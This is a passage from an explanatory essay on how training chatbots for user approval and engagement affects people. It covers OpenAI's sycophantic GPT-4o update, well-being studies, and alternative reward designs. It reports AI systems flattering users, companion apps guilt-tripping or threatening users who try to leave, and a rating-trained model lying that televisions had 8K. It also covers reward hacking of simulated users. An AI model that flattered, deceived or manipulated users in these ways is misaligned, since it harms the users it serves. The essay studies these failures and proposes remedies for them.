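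Florida supports this part of its case with press reports and academic studies, not internal OpenAI documents. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. A former OpenAI safety researcher's review of chats with Allan Brooks is more striking. ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and the review found that it agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is good evidence of how the model behaved with one person, but not of what OpenAI intended.

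The best evidence that OpenAI cared about engagement comes from its own staff. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and HH did well on it. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful enough to come back.

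Choosing a version partly because people return to it selects for engagement, but this differs from training a model to lengthen conversations. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's reward included time spent. Even without such a reward, a model trained for approval could learn to keep conversations going if users liked being asked for more.

The same spring, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, after a study with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed for months. Some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the researchers themselves weren't sure how hard to push. The delay seems to reflect low priority more than a plan to keep people talking.

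OpenAI probably didn't intend to make the model sycophantic, since its written rules prohibited sycophancy and it began withdrawing HH three days after the rollout finished. It can more fairly be criticised for rewarding user approval, favouring versions that brought people back, and releasing one of them despite warnings from its own staff.

Internal records could change this account, but those that emerged from other court cases in 2026 concern different matters. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) covers unsealed documents about the threat to news publishers. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Her testimony is relevant to how OpenAI treats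 its release checks, but it was not about the April update.

According to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and on how the company maintains engagement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI was cooperating with a wider investigation by several states. The most useful records would be the weights in HH's reward and the figures managers saw before approving HH.

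### Did the update harm people?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't attribute these cases to HH in particular, which was fully available for only about three days before the rollback began.

Some of the trouble started before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders were receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. Brooks's delusion lasted for weeks. If sycophancy contributed to these cases, GPT-4o's behaviour throughout the spring, including GG's, is a more likely cause than the one update that OpenAI withdrew.

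Case reports also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. After releasing GPT-5, which was designed to be less validating, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With so many users, a reporter could find 50 terrible cases even if the chatbot had caused none of them. Still, the transcripts are worrying, and some doctors think a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can trigger or worsen such episodes. OpenAI and others say it isn't yet clear how much the technology contributes.

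Like Meta, OpenAI could have collected better evidence from its A/B test. Suppose each group had 100,000 users and 0.07% of those on the older version, or about 70 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania during the test. If HH raised the rate by half, its group would contain about 105 such users, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Such signs aren't proof of harm, but a difference between randomly assigned groups would be much stronger evidence than a collection of individual cases. OpenAI wasn't looking for such a difference. At the time, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

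## Whether users who engage more are better or worse off

Meta and OpenAI randomly assigned real users to different versions of their chatbots, but published nothing on how those versions affected users' well-being. Academic researchers have measured well-being, though usually with fewer people and over shorter periods. Some ran experiments, while others compared people who had chosen how much to use a chatbot, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effects from existing differences between heavy and light users.

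### Staying after saying goodbye

A user who says she is leaving has told the chatbot what she wants, so engagement after that point is a useful test case. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied this moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

The researchers first audited six companion apps. In each conversation, they waited for the chatbot's fourth reply and then sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out". They collected 200 answers per app, and two of the researchers checked each one for emotional manipulation. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none.

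Chai's low rate is surprising because its published training method favoured replies that drew at least two more messages, which ought to encourage a chatbot to try to keep a user who is leaving. But Chai may have changed its model since then, and the apps differ in other ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye however the company trained the model. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the cause of the behaviour, though it is good evidence of what users of these apps encounter. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training or from developers' instructions.

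To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 paid participants talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and got a randomly assigned reply, either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. They could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table combines results from the audit and the experiment.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative answers in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Time spent after the goodbye |
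|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
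| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | None | 0.23 | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some answers used two tactics at once.

All five lines kept people chatting longer than the ordinary farewell did. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that multiple is large partly because hardly anyone writes back after an ordinary farewell. In absolute terms, the promise of "one more thing" added 82 seconds and a little over three messages.

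The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back after a manipulative line. In three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. When one chatbot asked whether it mattered to the participant at all, the participant assured it that it had been "more than enough".

Enjoyment did not seem to be the reason people stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 participants, the "one more thing" line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57. The line worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. The curiosity scores statistically accounted for only about seven seconds of extra time, so the questionnaire explained little of why people stayed. In a 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas writes that people who sensed an intention to manipulate them were less likely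 to stay because they were curious.

People can't always sense it, though. In a final experiment, 1,137 participants read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot said it needed the user, 74 after it described grabbing the user's arm, and only 43 after the "one more thing" line. That line held people longest but was among the tactics they minded least, so a company that tracked both engagement and complaints could still miss it.

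These experiments show that chatbots can have hooks, which lengthen a conversation without helping the user, as the earlier worked model assumed. They don't establish that anyone was harmed, because 82 seconds is a small loss and nobody followed up with the participants.

The pressure can be much heavier in longer relationships. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into further conversation and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this is. But guilt might matter more to someone who has been attached to a companion for months than it did in De Freitas's one-off chats, where it explained none of the extra engagement.

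### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the study behind OpenAI's internal debate about break reminders. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and 981 of them finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT and a type of daily conversation. The version was text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant and professional one. The conversations were about personal topics, such as a treasured memory, practical topics, such as budgeting, or anything the participant chose. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic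 use, meaning use with signs of compulsion.

In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of either the chatbot version or the task on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The study did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT, so the link between use and loneliness is a correlation. ChatGPT may have made heavy users lonelier, but other events may have increased both use and loneliness. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week may have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result of the breakup. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start can't rule this out, because the breakup happened after the study began.

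A companion paper, Phang, Lampe and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), summarises the trial differently, reporting that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, "when controlling for usage duration". That adjustment can undo the benefit of randomisation. Suppose the engaging voice has no effect on loneliness but is fun, so some contented people use it for an hour a day, while only lonely people use text for that long. Among people who used ChatGPT for an hour a day, the voice group would then look less lonely. The revised analysis, which showed no effect of the assigned version, is safer to use.

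The comparison between the two voices was the closest the trial came to testing whether a more engaging chatbot harms people, and it found no sign of harm. This doesn't rule out harm from an engaging personality. With about 327 people using each version, the trial would probably have missed effects smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, and four weeks may have been too short. The difference between the voices also came from written instructions, not from training, and people assigned to a voice could still type instead.

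The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it, because every participant used it. On average people were slightly less lonely after four weeks and spent less time with others, but either change might have happened anyway. More than 60% of the 2,539 people who joined the study did not complete it. If people who found the daily chats upsetting were more likely to drop out, the results would look too favourable.

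Phang and colleagues compared the participants by total time spent. Among the tenth who spent the most time, socialising fell significantly and emotional dependence rose significantly. People in this group had most often been assigned the engaging voice with no set task. The engaging voice may have led some people to use the chatbot heavily, but Phang and colleagues did not test this.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. They used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support, in more than 3 million conversations. They focused particularly on people who were among the top 1,000 users of voice mode on at least one day. Even among these heavy users, most hardly ever showed a given cue, while a few showed it in more than half their conversations. Over time, most people's emotional use stayed flat or fell, but a small group's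 rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

This concentration is hard to see in an average. If one user in fifty becomes dependent while the rest are fine, the average score barely changes. The average rating also barely changed when Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit 2% of its users.

A longer study followed more than 2,000 people for a year, surveying them every three months. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that people who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. Both links were small and about the same size. Because the study tracked which came first, it is better evidence than a single survey, but a third factor could still drive both loneliness and chatbot use. For that reason,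 co-author Dunigan Folk declined to call the pattern a spiral, though he thinks it suggests a feedback loop. The participants came from four English-speaking countries, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

### What people use a companion for

Heavy use doesn't always go with lower well-being. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. The researchers combined participants' answers about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging into one measure of well-being. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chats, which contained almost 465,000 messages.

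People who used the chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being (regression coefficient +0.27), but people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (−0.48). The regression estimated each link while holding the other factors fixed.

They then checked whether intensity had the same link with well-being for both kinds of user. For people with other main purposes, the coefficient on intensity was +0.30. For companionship users it was lower by 0.31:

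0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Among companionship users, the heavier ones were about as well off as the lighter ones, while for everyone else, heavier use went with higher well-being. News coverage tends to describe this, less accurately, as intense companionship being worse for people.

For self-disclosure, meaning willingness to tell the chatbot personal things, the pattern really was negative. The coefficient was +0.08 for other users and lower by 0.38 for companionship users:

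0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

Companionship users who disclosed more were worse off than those who disclosed less. In human relationships, disclosure usually goes with higher well-being.

Both of these differences depend on how the researchers identified companionship users. Only 11.8% of participants, or about 133 people, named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Under that broader definition, companionship was still associated with lower well-being, but neither difference was statistically significant. The intensity scale also measures more than time, since it covers things like pride in using the chatbots. People who are proud of a hobby are probably happier than people who are ashamed of it, even if both spend the same hours on it.

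The greatest uncertainty is whether the chatbot use or the unhappiness came first. The survey measured people only once, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. The donated chats make this explanation quite plausible for self-disclosure. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was very probably unhappy before opening the app. Zhang and colleagues are careful about this, but a news article from Stanford's own AI institute is headlined *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), and a single survey can't establish that effect.

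The study also offers some evidence that companion chatbots don't make up for having few friends. People with smaller social networks had lower well-being and were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. If the chatbots compensated for a small network, its link with low well-being should be weaker among companionship users. It wasn't, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 6.5 to 1. This is a correlation, but it counts against the hope that companions mostly help isolated people.

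### Evidence that companions reduce loneliness

The strongest contrary evidence comes from De Freitas, who also led the farewell study. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), he and his colleagues point out that most earlier research interviewed people who already used companion apps. Such people may have stayed because the app suited them. So the team ran experiments, which they believe were the first to test whether companions cause loneliness to fall.

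Loneliness fell more after people talked to an AI companion than after they watched YouTube, journaled or used a task-based AI assistant, according to a 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. It fell about as much after a conversation with a human stranger. Earlier reviews had found no conclusive evidence that other technologies reliably reduce loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues limit their conclusion to "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week, as quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

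These experiments are stronger evidence about cause and effect than the surveys. If a lonely person feels less lonely every evening for a week, most people would consider that a real benefit, and a company that gets her to come back for it has done her some good. Such a result also shows that engagement and benefit can rise together in companion products, not just in tools for tasks such as fixing spreadsheets.

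A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia reached a less favourable result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to spend time each day texting another first-year student they didn't know, talking to a supportive chatbot named Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. The students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

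Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journaling groups. Only the fall from texting a student was statistically significant. Students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, but their loneliness had not fallen significantly after two weeks.

The comparison between Sam and the other student may not be entirely fair. According to the review of companion research, the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, it would have been at a disadvantage. The comparison between Sam and the journal avoids the problem of the earlier meeting, but not the uncertainty about Sam's memory.

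After the trial ended, the students who had texted another person were the most likely to keep doing it, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. Voluntary return therefore tracked the benefit to some extent, since people were most likely to keep up the activity that had reduced loneliness. But more people continued with the chatbot than with the journal, although it had done no more for their loneliness. They may have come back for the better mood, and we can't tell that apart from a lasting benefit using retention figures alone.

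### Duration, population and what researchers measure

De Freitas found that a companion chatbot worked better than journaling, but the UBC team found that it didn't. Duration could explain some of this difference, since De Freitas's experiments lasted up to a week and the UBC team's lasted two. If the comfort wears off, a benefit will appear in short studies but not in longer ones. Still, one extra week seems too little to explain the whole difference.

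The choice of measure probably matters more. De Freitas's team asked how lonely people felt at the time, while the UBC questionnaire measures a more general sense of being left out or lacking companionship. A good conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an evening without giving them more companionship in their life. Students in the UBC trial felt better after each chat but were no less lonely at the end than the students who kept a journal. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible.

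Whether a companion chatbot benefits a user also depends on what it replaces. It may be better than an hour of YouTube but worse than talking to another lonely student down the corridor. Folk suggests that people could be using AI in place of a person who would have been more rewarding, and another study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less interaction with people. Neither result proves that chatbots displace human contact, but the UBC trial shows why users would be worse off if they did.

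Whether the effects differ between populations is harder to assess. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC study's senior author, notes that students have many opportunities to meet people, and that companions might do more for isolated groups such as the elderly. That is plausible, because the elderly may not have anybody to text instead. Zhang's data are evidence against it, since the people with the smallest networks got no visible advantage from companionship. A randomised trial among isolated older people would be far more convincing than either argument.

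People may also react differently to the same chatbot. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that identical systems intensify the emotional state a user already has, which helps some people and harms others. If so, the average effect of companions could be close to zero and hide large effects in both directions. The interviews can suggest that this amplification happens but can't test it, because all 30 people had already chosen these relationships.

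Researchers at UBC and Stanford independently suggest a reason why comfort from a chatbot might not last. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. According to Stanford University (2026), Zhang and Zhao similarly suspect that disclosure helps less when the other side has nothing of its own to disclose. If so, a company can't fix the problem by making its chatbot kinder. But the UBC researchers didn't vary how much support users could give, so the explanation is still a guess. Companions that claim to need care, like those Hiniker describes, let users give support but also make it harder for them to leave.

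### When users prefer the worse advice

Chatbots can harm users in ways other than loneliness, and companies can train them to maximize things other than conversation length. If a company trains on user approval, the relevant question is whether people give higher ratings to replies that serve them worse.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) describes experiments in which participants who had a conflict with someone received advice from either a sycophantic model or one that didn't flatter them. Those who got the sycophantic advice became less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, but they rated the advice as higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

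Flattery therefore raised approval and expected engagement while making people less inclined to repair a relationship. A possible reason is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to ask the user to consider that person's point of view. The researchers found the effect across a broad range of people, which suggests that people don't have to be lonely or gullible to be susceptible.

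Some users might be better off not repairing a conflict, for example with a friend who keeps borrowing money and lying about it. But a sycophantic model takes the user's side whether or not she is right, so it also steers people away from relationships worth repairing. A more serious limitation is that the experiments measured what people intended to do, and someone who leaves the chat determined not to apologise may still apologise the next morning.

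In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai. This is the risk that a conversation will weaken the user's grip on their own beliefs, values or actions. In some cases Claude told users they were right to think others were persecuting them. In others it passed firm moral judgement on a person it had only heard about, or wrote an entire personal message that the user then appeared to send word for word.

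Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. The risk to any one user is low at that rate, but a product with millions of users could still have many severe cases. They were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and disempowerment potential became more common over time. The figures measure only potential disempowerment, because the researchers couldn't see what happened to people after the chat.

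Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential. Topic could explain part of this correlation, since people may rate a conversation about their marriage more kindly than one about a tax form, and conversations about marriages carry more risk. Still, the correlation is consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophancy itself caused people to approve more of the advice.

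Sharma and colleagues found that harmful validation was also associated with higher ratings from real people. This addresses a possible objection to the experiment by Williams and colleagues, that its simulated users were instructed to reward harmful validation and real people might not. Together, the findings are a concern for developers who train on thumbs-ups, because a reward model trained on the real people's ratings could learn to score conversations with harmful validation highly, unless something else in the training prevented it.

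### What nobody has randomised

The experiments support fairly narrow causal claims. A chatbot's manipulative response to a goodbye keeps people talking but doesn't make them enjoy the conversation more. Talking with a companion chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while, but over two weeks, texting a fellow student reduces students' loneliness and texting a chatbot doesn't. Sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict and more willing to come back for more advice. The more alarming claims, that heavy use makes people lonely or that confiding in a companion chatbot makes them unhappy, rest on correlations. They could be true, and the year-long study makes the first somewhat more likely, but no experiment has yet confirmed them.

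None of these studies randomised the training objective. De Freitas's team had their chatbot send farewell lines copied from real apps, the MIT and OpenAI researchers changed their chatbot's personality with instructions, and the UBC team told their chatbot, Sam, to be supportive. The studies show how these behaviours affect people, but not whether training for engagement produces them or to what extent.

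The experiments at Chai and Meta came closer, but they measured engagement rather than benefit. Williams and colleagues trained a model on approval, but the users were simulated.

Some studies show what models learn from a reward, and others show how people respond to a behaviour, but connecting the two sets of findings requires an assumption. A company could test the effect of engagement rewards on users directly. It could train two chatbots from the same starting model, one with an engagement reward and one without, assign them to users at random for several months, and then ask those users about their well-being.

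Such a trial would usually need about 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in loneliness. Chai's tests had 10,000 new users per group, so a survey answered by one in six would have been enough. The difficulty would be reaching people who had stopped using the app, some because it no longer did them any good and others because they no longer needed it.

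## Changing the reward

A company that found its engagement reward was harming users would need to reward something else. It could ask users for their opinion later, score whole conversations instead of single replies, limit the influence of user signals, or train directly for long-term well-being. Each option needs a different measurement, and a model can learn to exploit any of them.

### Asking after the consequences

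When the accounts clerk rates a chatbot's advice about quitting her job, she is partly predicting how quitting will turn out, and the chatbot has influenced that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. They propose collecting the rating after the person has seen what happened. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some would be harmful, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates the consequences.

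The researchers tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. A simulated customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and chooses one of three televisions or none. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. After the customer has asked questions and decided, a language model, called a "world model", supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K. The customer then compares two of these experiences and picks the better one, and training makes the chatbot's replies more like those in the preferred experience. The researchers also trained other chatbots on comparisons the customer made before learning the outcomes.

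They scored the customer's benefit separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,200 gets 0.8.

One model trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit to users fell to −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that televisions had 8K when they didn't. When the same model was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was only 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18.

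The researchers then had 200 real people shop with the help of pre-written replies from two other chatbots, one trained each way:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

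Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The method discourages lying because the world model isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, so falsely claiming that a television has 8K doesn't improve the simulated picture. The world model doesn't have to be very good. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant's own model to simulate outcomes, the benefit was still 0.12.

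A chatbot could still exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator tends to predict that people who quit their jobs end up happy, training will favour advice to quit, even if the chatbot never says anything false. Ratings given in hindsight can also miss lost opportunities. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything got no further information, so their second rating couldn't penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

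Liang and colleagues also show mathematically how much a limited period of hindsight can miss. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, then looking N steps ahead misjudges the difference between two policies by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. The guarantee depends on discounting the future. If a step is a month, a loss 20 months away counts for 12% of the same loss today, and the clerk might not agree to that discount. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) treats how to weigh present against long-term well-being as an open question, and choosing γ is one way to answer it.

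Simulating whether a television has 8K is also much easier than simulating a year of someone's life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulations.

The alternative is to wait and ask real people, which Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* with a browser extension called BITE. When someone discusses a topic such as travel or shopping with a chatbot, BITE asks for a rating. If a closely related email, such as a booking confirmation, later appears in the person's Gmail, BITE shows the old conversation and asks again.

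Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and got a second rating for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of those. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his ratings for a school project after reading some papers on the subject.

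The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and several other ratings showed no significant change. The sample is tiny, and 69% of the conversations concerned homework. BITE didn't train a model on the second ratings, and 44 hours is too soon for the clerk's savings to run out. But the study gives some idea of how hard it is to collect delayed feedback. Participants were paid up to $100 each but gave no second rating for more than half of the conversations, and linking a chat to its consequences required reading their email.

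### Scoring the whole conversation

Suppose a user's spreadsheet won't add up. One chatbot finds the problem in 4 turns, while another takes 12 turns and solves it equally well. A reward for length gives them 4 and 12 points, so it favours the slower one. Suppose instead that solving the problem is worth 10 points and each turn costs half a point:

10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8

10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4

Now the quicker chatbot scores higher. The longer conversation could still score higher if its value were more than four points greater, perhaps because it also showed the user how to avoid the mistake next time.

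Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on a reward of this kind. For a conversation t and a user's goal g, it is roughly:

R(t, g) = S(t, g) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J(t)

S measures how well the final result matches a reference solution, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The middle term subtracts a penalty for the text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of one point, and λ sets the penalty per token. J is a score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives for qualities such as interactivity.

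The researchers scored each reply by having another language model play the user, simulating the next few turns, and averaging the reward over the simulated conversations. A clarifying question can then be rewarded for the better answer that follows, which was not the case with Meta's thumbs-up data.

In one test, the simulated user asked for code to split a text file into words. The original model wrote code that also converted everything to lowercase and deleted common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained model first asked what the user needed. A judge that scored only the immediate reply rated the original model's code higher because it looked more complete, although it was wrong. When the scoring took the next two turns into account, the trained model's reply rated higher.

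Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. They also spent 15.6% less time than those who used an assistant merely instructed to ask questions, which tended to ask unnecessary ones.

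This is good evidence that rewarding whole conversations can make an assistant more satisfying without taking up more of people's time. But everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't test whether the training lets people finish in fewer messages. People also rated their satisfaction immediately, and nobody asked them a month later whether the personal statement had worked.

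The reward also encouraged the model to ask too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it gave a direct answer to only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%. One participant complained of having to repeat information. The interactivity score may have contributed, since a judge can count a needless question as collaboration.

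#### When the user wants company

Penalising the length of a conversation works badly when the user wants a long one. Suppose a widower wants to spend an evening talking about his wife, and the conversation lasts 40 turns. Even if a judge gives it the full 10 points, the penalty of half a point per turn brings the total to −10. Two polite messages ending with the number of a bereavement helpline might be worth only 3 points to him, but they would score 2 after the penalty, so training would favour them over the conversation he wanted.

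The company could drop the penalty when a user wants companionship, but the chatbot would then get a higher reward for turning a spreadsheet question into a long talk about how stressful the job is. The cap used by Wu and colleagues has a similar problem. It limits the penalty for the widower's long evening to one point, but once any conversation reaches the cap, further padding adds no penalty.

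Penalizing time can also make dishonesty more attractive if the user's approval determines the value of the task. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, where users couldn't see that the software had failed, falsely confirming a table takes one turn and would score 9.5 under the formula above, while admitting the failure and finding another restaurant might take six turns and score 7. Checking the actual result avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues had reference solutions to check against, but a conversation about grief has none.

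#### Training on simulated users

Scoring future turns usually requires a simulated user, and a chatbot can learn to do well with the simulated user without becoming any better for people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the user simulator. Two judge models scored each full conversation.

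One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user. The assistant it trained earned higher rewards in simulation, but in a study with 283 people it beat the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers made another simulator by training a language model on messages from real chatbot users, and the assistant trained with it won 58.1% of the time. Role-playing models tend to be more cooperative and tidy than people, who phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

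In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards while its competence at the task fell. A more varied simulator reduced the problem. Developers should therefore be suspicious of a conversation-level reward that rises quickly, at least until they have tested the model with people or with a simulator it wasn't trained with.

### Weights, ceilings and constraints

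Companies may not want to give up user signals, which contain real information about what people like. They can combine them with other rewards instead. Han and colleagues, whose work on predicting heart reactions at Meta came up earlier, also trained Meta AI to earn them. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, then tried three weights for predicted hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

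| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so even the 28% increase adds only 28 hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. If that score is roughly right, the company made every user's replies somewhat less helpful so that a very small number of users would be visibly more pleased.

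The chatbot also learned to say goodbye too often. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye unprompted. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a wonderful day and said "Bye!" again and again. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

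Han and colleagues' chatbot was rewarded for approval and learned to end conversations, while the companion apps in De Freitas's audit tried to stop people from leaving. A company could reward both approval and longer conversations, hoping that the biases of the two rewards would cancel out, but a flattering chatbot that keeps people talking could score well on both.

Lowering the weight on hearts to 0.1 reduced the damage, and Han and colleagues considered that version a healthy balance. OpenAI's April update showed how adding a signal can upset such a balance. With any fixed weight, enough approval can still make up for poor help. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that helpfulness acts as a constraint.

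*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form of this approach. Training maximises one main objective while keeping the others above minimum thresholds:

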